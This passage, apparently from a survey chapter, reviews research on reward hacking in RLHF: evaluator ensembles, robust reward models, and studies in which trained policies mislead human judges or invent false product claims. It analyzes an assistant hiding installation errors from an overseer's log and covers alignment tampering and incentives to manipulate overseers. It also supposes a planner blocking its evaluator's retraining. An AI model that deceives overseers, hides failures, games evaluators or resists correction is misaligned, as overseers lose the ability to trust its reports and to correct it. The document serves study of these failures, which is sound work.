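None of these limits corrects the evaluator's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" for that reason, and notes that several large training runs have succeeded without one. Those runs mostly used rule-based rewards, such as a check of the final answer to a math problem. With such rewards, developers have less reason to worry about errors in the reward and more reason to let the policy move away from the reference model.

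A newer alternative steers the policy away from errors without tying it to its starting point. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the output would make the score collapse. For example, a wrong answer might fool a judge only in one peculiar format, while a right answer stays right in any format. They therefore penalize how strongly the expected score responds to small changes in the policy's parameters.

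In one run, Ackermann and colleagues trained a small language model on grade-school math, using scores from another language model that had the correct answers. Steepness rose sharply just as true accuracy collapsed, and penalizing it prevented the collapse. The method also beat a KL penalty in training against a reward model, as measured by a GPT judge's preferences. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether it keeps a policy out of regions that are flat but wrong. A bias toward long answers could be such a region, because a padded answer stays long when it is reworded.

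### Combining evaluators and distrusting high scores

Another repair is to train several evaluators and average their scores. If J evaluators have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five evaluators with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 0.6 of the original, and adding more evaluators can't bring it below half. Similar networks trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, and a search will find the mistakes they share.

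Developers who watch for disagreement among evaluators can catch only errors that the evaluators do not all share. Afrin and Shihab prove that shared errors can't be detected from the scores alone. Suppose all five evaluators give a padded answer 9 points. The answer may be worth 9, or it may be worth 4 and all five overrate it by 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so developers need outside evidence of quality to tell which is true.

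Their experiments show modest gains. In one test, four evaluators reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. That figure may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all four share. In another test, they had a small language model write up to 32 answers to each of 320 math problems and tried every combination of five evaluators. All five together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Combining them also clearly reduced how much they overstated the quality of the winning answers. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the plain average at picking correct answers. The model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the evaluators had few correct answers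 to find, and the result might differ with a stronger model.

Averaging is the mildest of several rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common ones from a single pessimistic formula:

adjusted score = −c · ln(average of e^(−score/c))

The constant c sets the degree of pessimism. If two evaluators give an answer 8 and 2, a very large c yields their average, 5, and a c close to zero yields the lower score, 2. With c at 10, the result is about 4.6, close to what a third common rule gives by subtracting a small penalty for disagreement from the average. With c at 1, it is about 2.7. A pessimistic rule helps when the evaluators disagree about unfamiliar outputs, but if both give a bad answer 8, every version of the formula also gives it 8.

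A single evaluator can supply its own warning signal. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on a language model's ordinary answers. The prediction is accurate for answers like those and poor for strange ones, so they subtracted the prediction error from the score. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, sampling up to 512 answers per problem:

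| Selection by | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| Reward model with the penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |

The penalty removed most of the decline. But choosing the least strange answer, ignoring the reward model's score, did almost as well. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it did much better. Accuracy when choosing among 512 answers was 22.1% with the penalty alone, 11.0% with the penalty and reward model combined, and 1.7% with the reward model alone. The reward model was evidently a poor guide on these tasks, and the language model's ordinary answers were right more often than the ones it scored highly. This is a strong result against exploitation, but a rule that prefers ordinary answers would be less useful where the best answer is unusual. It also doesn't correct for false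 cues that are common in ordinary answers.

### Training evaluators to ignore false cues

Improving the evaluator addresses its errors directly. Developers can correct for a known false cue, such as length, but they can't list every false cue in advance. Two methods published in 2026 try to remove false cues without such a list.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, score an answer by adding up many features, none of which can lower the score. Training pushes most features toward zero, both within each answer and across the whole dataset, so a feature keeps its influence only if it consistently helps explain people's choices. They tested the evaluator on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. A standard evaluator picked the better answer only 33.6% of the time, well below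 chance. Its scores had a correlation of 0.488 with length, compared with 0.123 for the new evaluator.

In their best-of-n tests, the standard evaluator showed the usual decline while the new one stayed in line with a gold model. They also trained a chatbot against the new evaluator and had two experts compare 50 pairs of answers from the trained chatbot and the starting model. The experts preferred the trained chatbot 51% of the time and the starting model 31%, with the rest ties. Such direct evidence from people is rare, but the sample is small, and the comparison doesn't show how a chatbot trained against a standard evaluator would have done.

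In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the evaluator's internal description of an answer into two parts and let only one affect the score. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the description until those predictions fail. This should move what people care about into the part that affects the score, leaving length and stock phrases in the other.

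To test this, the researchers planted a false cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. They then tested the evaluators on pairs where the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with training on clean data, the cue lowered a standard evaluator's accuracy by 11.4 points and the new evaluator's by 1.7. In a separate experiment, policies trained on math problems reached 74.0% accuracy with the new evaluator and 67.8% with a standard one. A third evaluator, InfoRM, was also designed to filter out irrelevant information, but the score it gave kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell to 48.0%. InfoRM had been one of the strongest competing methods in the tests by Duan and colleagues, so an evaluator's success on one set of tasks is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

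The planted phrase was a false cue by construction, since it had no effect on which answers people had preferred. Real cues are less clear-cut because annotators themselves may be swayed by them. If annotators favor length or flattery, an evaluator that gives no weight to these cues has moved away from H and closer to V. That may be what the designers want, but comparisons from the same annotators can't show which cues should count. The math results don't settle this either, because they measure whether answers are correct, which is V, and so combine the evaluator's errors with any errors in the preferences it learned from.

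### Agents that plan

The policies in these experiments found high-scoring outputs by producing them. An agent that can predict the results of its actions could find them in advance by searching through plans it has never tried. The danger would remain even if human feedback were perfect, so that H always equaled V, as long as a learned evaluator did most of the scoring. For example, when researchers adjust an image to maximize an early classifier's "dog" score, the result is more doglike than random noise but is plainly not a picture of a dog. A planner that searched as hard for situations its evaluator rated highly might find something equally far from what people wanted, and then try to bring it about.

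Retraining the evaluator does not protect against a plan that does irreversible harm the first time, because people can rate the result poorly only after the harm is done. A capable planner might also foresee that the developers would retrain the evaluator and stop them, because retraining would lower the planner's score under the current evaluator.

One reply is that evaluators will become more robust as models improve, perhaps enough that the situations they rate highest are good. The finding that larger evaluators withstand more optimization partly supports this. But Gao and colleagues tested policies that did not plan, and they warn that their scaling laws may not hold once systems can deliberately manipulate an evaluator. To withstand a planner, an evaluator would have to correctly judge nearly every situation the planner could think of, including ones unlike its training data.

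Recognizing an unfamiliar situation may be easier than judging it, so developers could penalize anything too unfamiliar, much as Yu and colleagues do with answers. The planner would then have to fool the detector as well. But the penalty adds a new error to the objective, because people do not object to novelty as such. An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar might reject a new medical treatment, or even act to keep the world from changing. Relying on the most pessimistic of several evaluators has a similar drawback. Restricting the agent to plans people have approved in advance would be safe but would give up much of the benefit of an agent that plans.

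Another reply is that the evaluator learned the training cases but generalized wrongly to others, which is an ordinary failure that calls for better training. This describes the cause fairly, but it doesn't make it any easier to work out how to train the evaluator better. Developers could instead drop the learned evaluator and train the agent directly on a limited amount of human judgement, or build an agent that remains uncertain about what people want and learns from how they act. The last approach needs a model of how people's actions reflect their wishes, and a planner could exploit errors in that model too.

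## How human mistakes pass into the evaluator

An evaluator that matched human judgement exactly would still repeat people's mistakes. If most annotators miss a certain kind of false claim, training makes answers containing such claims more common. Annotators don't judge the policy's answers during this training, but they would also miss these claims, because the evaluator learned the mistake from their judgements.

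Optimization can turn a mistake that some human judges make into one that the policy makes almost every time. Suppose 70% of judges prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The Bradley-Terry formula fits their choices best when the wrong answer scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, more than the right one. Suppose also that the starting model writes both answers equally often, and that the policy is trained to maximize its score minus β times its KL divergence from that model. If β is 0.1, the optimal policy writes the wrong answer nearly 5,000 times as often as the right one.

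Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones, because they shrink the differences between scores but leave the better answer ahead. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators' inconsistency is often not random, and found that it leaned in a particular direction in two RLHF datasets. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. An evaluator trained on the remaining annotators' judgments would learn from different verdicts on those prompts, though not necessarily correct ones.

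Not every trick that raises M will work on people. Wen and colleagues argue that exploiting the evaluator is easier than misleading humans, because the policy receives scores directly from the evaluator and never from humans, so a trick has to carry over from the evaluator to people. Many automatic rewards in earlier research were also crude. One summarizer learned to score well on ROUGE, a formula that counts words shared with a reference summary, by writing barely readable text. Wen and colleagues also consider such exploits less harmful, since people who recognize a bad output can reject it. Developers usually notice these exploits by checking a few examples, but a convincing wrong answer can mislead a developer as easily as it can an annotator.

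How much harder it is to mislead people than the evaluator depends on where the evaluator's errors come from. If the evaluator learned an error from people, a trick that exploits it will also work on them with no extra effort. Tricks that exploit the evaluator's own quirks will seldom work on a person.

### An experiment with human judges

Wen and colleagues used 150 hours of human evaluation on two tasks to test whether such tricks carry over to people. In the first task, drawn from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and groups of three to five people with no time limit had already determined the right answers. In the second task, drawn from the programming benchmark APPS, the model wrote a Python program, which counted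 as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

The researchers trained policies on three rewards. One evaluator for QuALITY had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments. Another had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train an evaluator, so they wrote a rule to imitate one. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and people's verdicts (0.49).

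The QuALITY judges were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option of running it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For 250 problems per task, they judged outputs from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

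| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific evaluator | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general evaluator | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely improved. The last column gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific evaluator and by 18.3 points on APPS. After training with the task-specific evaluator, judges were wrong more than half the time. Judges put in as much effort as before. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes both times, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the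 trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540).

Both versions of the model invented evidence for wrong answers, but the judges found the trained model's inventions more convincing. The trained model's arguments also contradicted themselves less often. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges gave up reading them and relied on tests. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

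Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong outputs persuasive.

Finally, Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it on cue. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on their own policy.

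### Problems in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on these results but found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* On QuALITY, the code cut the policy's input to a few hundred tokens, so the policy received only the beginning of each passage. They had the language model GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and in about 86–88% of cases it judged that they did not contain enough information to settle the question. The evaluators scored each argument without the passage, using only the question and the two possible answers.

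The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the evaluator couldn't recognize it. The policy could still raise its score by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained policy chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and then defended it.

They fixed one setup, QuALITY with the general evaluator. They gave the whole passage to both the policy and the evaluator, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

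 answered far more accurately than one trained with the same changes but shortened passages, which stayed close to chance. Even with shortened passages, though, accuracy no longer fell as the evaluator's score rose, so the newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their repaired policy learned to answer correctly more often, but its remaining wrong answers may still have become more convincing, which only human judges could test.

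Wen and colleagues replied in an earlier version of the critique, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They said they had deliberately made the rewards flawed to simulate flawed supervision, and had never prompted the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They added that withholding the passage from the evaluator imitated people who have no time to check a long text, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long inputs. They acknowledged that intention is a matter of degree and that people might draw the line elsewhere.

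The reply is more convincing about the evaluator than about the policy. Hurried people often skip the source, although the judges in this study, unlike the evaluator, could look up a quotation. But shortening the policy's passage does not imitate any human weakness, and it takes away the policy's chance to earn its reward honestly.

The experiment still supports the narrower claim that when a policy can't find the right answer and its evaluator can't recognize one, training can make wrong answers more convincing to people who weren't involved in that training. A hard enough task could create the same conditions even if the code had no faults. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

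The evidence for the programming result is stronger. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain these policies, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect. But because the reward was a rule and not a learned evaluator, this result shows only that a policy trained to pass hasty checks can get past people who check its work in a hurry.

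A policy can also learn to mislead when it has the facts. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested shopping assistants before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The assistant had information about each product, but the shopper saw only the price. When the assistant's information showed that a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, one model claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. The percentages count false claims and do not show how many shoppers would have believed them.

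### Overseers who see only part of what happened

The shoppers could not check the assistant's claims because they saw less than it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their overseer sees only a partial record of what the policy did, such as a log file. The overseer assigns a probability to each thing that might have happened and judges the work by its average worth across those possibilities. With unlimited comparisons, the evaluator copies these judgements exactly, so M equals H and all the error is judgement error.

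For each piece of work, let O be the amount by which the overseer overestimates it and U the amount by which they underestimate it. At least one of the two is always zero, and

H = V + O − U

The same equation holds for a policy's averages. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the best possible one:

| Failure | What the trained policy does |
|---|---|
| Deceptive inflation | Increases average overestimation and looks better to the overseer |
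| Overjustification | Reduces average underestimation and is truly worse |

They prove that if training produces a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy does not look best to the overseer, the trained policy must show at least one of two failures. The proof assumes that the same events always leave the same record. The trained policy looks better to the overseer than the best policy does but is actually worse, so the overseer's overestimation minus underestimation must be larger for the trained policy. Either the overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimation is lower, which is overjustification.

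In their main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses a further r points because the overseer dislikes concealment. The assistant can hide a failure by adding a short instruction that discards error messages. If CUDA then fails to install, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, as it would if the assistant had stopped there.

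Let p be the probability that an overseer who sees this log assigns to a hidden failure. The log then looks worth 1 − p(5 + r) points. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding looks better whenever

p < 5/(5 + r)

With r at 1, the threshold is 5/6. The overseer must be more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure before training favors honesty. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the three plans compare as follows:

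| Plan | True worth | How it looks if p = 50% | How it looks if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

At 50% suspicion, training selects the plan that hides errors, which the overseer overrates by 1.5 points on average. At 90%, training selects the honest plan, which is the best one.

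More suspicion can make the overseer's evaluation worse. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The best plan is now to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point, while trying to install CUDA without hiding errors is worth −2.5. But to an overseer with 90% suspicion, stopping looks like a hidden failure and seems worth −4.4. Training therefore favors an installation that will probably fail, because the visible error proves that the assistant is hiding nothing. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a doctoral student spending an entire meeting documenting last week's work and leaving no time to plan the next steps.

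Deceptive inflation is a form of misleading the overseer, but overjustification on its own is not, because the overseer can judge the chosen plan correctly and still be wrong about the better plan that the policy avoided. In that case, human error makes the policy worse even though the policy receives no undeserved approval.

Lang and colleagues checked the example with a simulated overseer, and the trained policy switched from hiding errors to showing them at the predicted threshold. The simulation could not show how suspicious real people are. The theory also keeps the overseer's suspicion fixed, but a person who discovered a hidden failure would presumably place less trust in the next log that showed no errors. A frozen evaluator would not adjust in this way, because it keeps the level of trust people had when they judged the policy, before it learned to hide anything.

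Developers could try to correct for what the overseer can't see, but they would need to know what the overseer believes, and even that may not be enough. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so comparing logs can't reveal how the overseer values each case. Lang and colleagues found that a corrected evaluator could still favor hiding errors.

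### A bias that comes with quality

An evaluator can also acquire a bias that its judges do not have. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to give both good and bad answers to prompts containing the words "can you", and to keep mentioning AI, relevant or not, only in the good ones. GPT-4.1, standing in for a human judge, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then trained an evaluator on pairs of the best and worst answers.

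In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12%, only the rejected one did. Twenty people who judged answers to 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. The judges were choosing answers for their quality rather than for mentioning AI. When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it preferred the one that did not mention AI 79.4% of the time. But the evaluator trained on GPT-4.1's rankings preferred the one that mentioned AI 76.9% of the time, because a comparison records which answer won but not the reason.

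Training against this evaluator raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. In separate experiments with best-of-n sampling, the researchers amplified nine other biases in the same way, including promoting Nike and claiming that one gender is superior.

In the main experiment, the bad answers were far worse than the good ones because the researchers had generated them with instructions to urge harmful actions. When the biased answers were only slightly better than the others, choosing the best of 16 still raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%, but the share did not rise when quality was about equal. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between bias and quality into the model, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

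The bias can also spread to other models. The researchers used the biased comparisons to train evaluators for two models that had no built-in link between quality and mentioning AI. The share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Refreshing the evaluator reduced the original problem only after several rounds. By then, both answers in most new comparisons mentioned AI, which weakened the false association, but the policy's quality also improved more slowly.

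Despite the name, alignment tampering need not influence the overseer. The judges keep the same beliefs and tastes, and the policy affects only which answers they compare. The main experiment is closest to exploiting the evaluator, because M is too high for answers that mention AI. But only the extra points for the mention itself were undeserved, and the overseer would not necessarily reject those answers, since most of them were better than the alternatives.

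Another experiment by Hahm and colleagues fits none of the three failures. They used four independent evaluators to pick the best of several answers from the biased model. All four preferred answers that didn't mention AI when content was similar, but the share of answers mentioning AI still rose. This could happen without any mistake by the evaluators, because the model rarely produced a good answer that didn't mention AI.

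A less obvious bias could also mislead the overseer. Someone who mistakes a planted Nike recommendation for neutral advice has a false belief about the answer, so H is higher than V. If repeated propaganda persuaded annotators and they began to rate it more highly, the policy would be changing the overseer. Hahm and colleagues did not test whether their judges' views shifted.

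## When influencing the overseer pays

A policy gains from changing its overseers' views only if the change increases its reward. Summary D persuaded its reader that good summaries leave out a study's limitations, but this increased its reward only after the developers refitted the evaluator to that reader. The training setup alone determined whether the persuasion was rewarded, and researchers can tell such setups apart by diagramming them.

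### Tracing a path from action to reward

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means the node at its tail may affect the node at its head. An arrow into a square shows what information the agent has when it decides.

Everitt and Hutter use these diagrams to look for instrumental goals, which are events that help an agent obtain reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause it and the event in turn raises its reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove a matching test for the drawing. An agent can have an incentive to control something, X, only if the arrows lead from its decision to X and on to a reward:

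decision → X → reward

Here X is the overseer's state. The policy's action must be able to affect that state, and the state must be able to affect the policy's reward.

The formal definition of an incentive to control X isolates the part of the reward that comes through X. Suppose a recommender's best choice is an angry political post, which gets a click 12% of the time. If the user saw the same post but stayed in the mood a neutral post would have left them in, they would click only 8% of the time. The difference of four percentage points (the numbers are invented) comes through the user's mood, so the recommender has an incentive to control that mood.

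A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal of influencing the overseer, because changing the overseer's state can't affect the reward if no path runs through that state. Even when a path exists, the goal might not arise, since the effect on the reward may be zero, too small to matter, or too hard for the policy to discover. A risky setup can also look safe if whoever draws the diagram leaves out an arrow.

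The test is relevant to whether influence counts as manipulation, because some definitions limit manipulation to intentional influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention so that an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps it achieve its objective. This definition requires the same kind of path as the test does.

### Three training setups

The three main setups differ in where the path through the overseer ends:

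| Setup | Path through the overseer | Does it reach the policy's reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen evaluator that scores single answers | answer → overseer's state | No |
| Refreshed evaluator | answer → overseer's state → new ratings → next evaluator → later scores | Only if training counts the later scores |
| User who rates the conversation | early reply → user's state → later messages and rating | Yes |

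With a frozen evaluator, the answer may affect anyone who reads it, but no arrow leads from that reader to the score.

When the evaluator is periodically updated from the overseer's new judgments, influencing the overseer can increase the policy's reward if the training algorithm credits earlier answers for later evaluators' scores. If each round trains the policy only on the current evaluator's scores, any effect on the next evaluator is not part of that reward.

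Influencing a user can affect the rating within minutes if the user responds in the same conversation. A compliment in the first reply can improve the user's mood, which can raise the rating at the end. Freezing an evaluator does not always prevent this. If the evaluator scores whole conversations, including the user's messages, a compliment may raise the score by making the user write warmly.

### The argument for freezing the evaluator

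The case for a frozen evaluator rests on four premises:

1. Training gives a policy an incentive to change the overseer only if the change can raise the policy's reward.
2. The policy's whole reward is the evaluator's score, which depends on the prompt and the answer.
3. The overseer's present state can't alter how the evaluator scores, because the developers fitted it beforehand and will not refit it.
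4. The overseer's present state can't alter what the evaluator scores, because the prompts come from a fixed list and each answer stands alone.

Given these premises, training gives the policy no incentive to change the overseer. The second premise is false if developers add live user ratings to the reward, and the fourth is false in long conversations with real people.

Everitt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a recommender. They propose rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, rather than for the user's actual clicks. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it would still gain by showing posts that the model predicts the user will like.

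The argument covers changing the overseer but not misleading them, because a frozen evaluator keeps whatever mistakes it learned from people.

Removing a policy's incentive to influence people also does not necessarily stop it from influencing them as a side effect, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Removing the incentive is safe only if the thing that might be affected is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare something stable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say that proving stability is an open problem.

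### Influence already present in the labels

A frozen evaluator preserves the judgement of the people who labeled its data, including any influence they were under at the time. Everitt and colleagues warn that their click model must predict the original user's clicks without the effect of earlier posts. They suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

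Labels can also depend on what the labeler believes about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A labeler who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road, and one who doubts it will prefer the long one. If the first labeler is wrong, training on their preference could send the car over the edge. In a study with human labelers, the researchers used priming to change such beliefs, and the labelers' preferences shifted by a statistically significant amount. Because the experimenters did the priming, the study doesn't show that trained policies exert this influence.

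This objection leaves the four premises intact, since a new policy still gains nothing by changing anyone, but it weakens the reason for freezing the evaluator. If D's converted readers had supplied the original labels, a frozen evaluator would favor summaries without caveats for as long as the developers used it, and the ratings would not reveal the problem. As *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues, a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

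### A loop across training rounds

The third premise no longer holds when developers refresh the evaluator. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes repeated refreshing as a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. Each evaluator shapes a policy, and that policy's outputs become data for the next evaluator. An evaluator is "performatively stable" if developers can optimize a policy against it, retrain it on data from that policy, and get the same evaluator back.

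A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining approaches a single stable evaluator at a steady rate under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the evaluator changes the data only slightly. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a small change in scores can make a very different policy optimal.

This loop can exist when only the outputs change and the people rating them keep the same standards. If those standards change too, a stable evaluator may be a bad one. Once D has led its readers to prefer it, developers could refit the evaluator to those readers every month, and it would rank D highest each time.

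The loop gives a policy an incentive to change people only if some part of the process compares results over more than one round. If each round maximizes only that round's scores, overseers may still drift toward a policy's style, but training won't have favored the drift.

### Selection that no single step aims at

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how such a comparison can enter unnoticed. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behavior. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable. Some of these shifts are welcome, such as when a collision alarm leads to fewer near-collisions.

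An incentive for a behavior can be present without affecting what a system learns. It is present if the behavior would improve performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behavior more often than chance. Training that considers only immediate results can hide an incentive to change users, but a small change to the training method can reveal it.

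They tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. This resembles giving up reward now to change a user in a way that brings more reward later. The researchers trained their learners to maximize only the current reward, so the learners should have defected, and with the basic algorithm they almost always did.

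The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. The inner algorithm still ignored the future, but learners that had cooperated on the previous step earned more when the outer loop compared them, so more of them survived.

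Some learners cooperated even without this selection. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, the learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate right after cooperating, when rewards are higher, so it can attribute to its current move a reward that the previous move caused.

A company adds a similar outer loop if it trains several chatbots against a frozen evaluator, tries each on users for a month and keeps the one with the best ratings. Choosing a training signal can also add one. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly because these reactions track longer-term measures such as whether users return. A signal that developers choose for its long-run results may also favor long-run effects on users. Krueger and colleagues built the incentive into a tiny game, so their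 results show that selection can reveal it but don't measure how often this happens in products. They found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender.

### Habits that carry over to people

The frozen-evaluator argument is about what training rewards. After release, a policy acts on what it has learned and may treat people as it treated the evaluator. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass a simple automatic rule, and human judges then accepted its wrong programs more often. Those programs misled people, but a habit of arguing persuasively could also change readers' standards over time.

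*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites evidence from production systems that reward hacking learned in one environment generalizes to broader misalignment. This makes the worry about manipulation more credible, although a model that has learned to cheat on tests has not necessarily learned to influence its users' opinions.

A diagram of the training setup can't resolve this objection. Everitt and Hutter analyze only whether the training objective rewards tampering, and set aside the possibility that a trained model pursues its own objective. If a policy has learned to seek approval in general, the diagram of its behavior after release has a different reward node, and there may be a path to that node through the user.

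### Learning what to reward while acting on it

Refreshing an evaluator means learning what to reward while a policy is already acting on earlier lessons. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, asked when an agent in that position can steer what it learns. Their simplest example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking pays 10 points if the answer was "banker", and medicine pays 1 if it was "doctor". What the child can gain by choosing whom to ask depends on what the parents would say:

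| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent does | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with both careers equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each career with equal probability, independently | Changes the answer when they disagree, but not the average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | Decides the career | Riggable |

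Learning is unriggable if no policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. In the second case, each parent is equally likely to answer "banker" or "doctor", so the child can't change the average by choosing which parent to ask.

Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition. The correct reward function must depend only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter:

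P(R given history) = Σ P(R given environment) · P(environment given history)

The sum is over the possible environments. The second case fails this condition because, when the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", no prior fact makes either career correct, and the child determines the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

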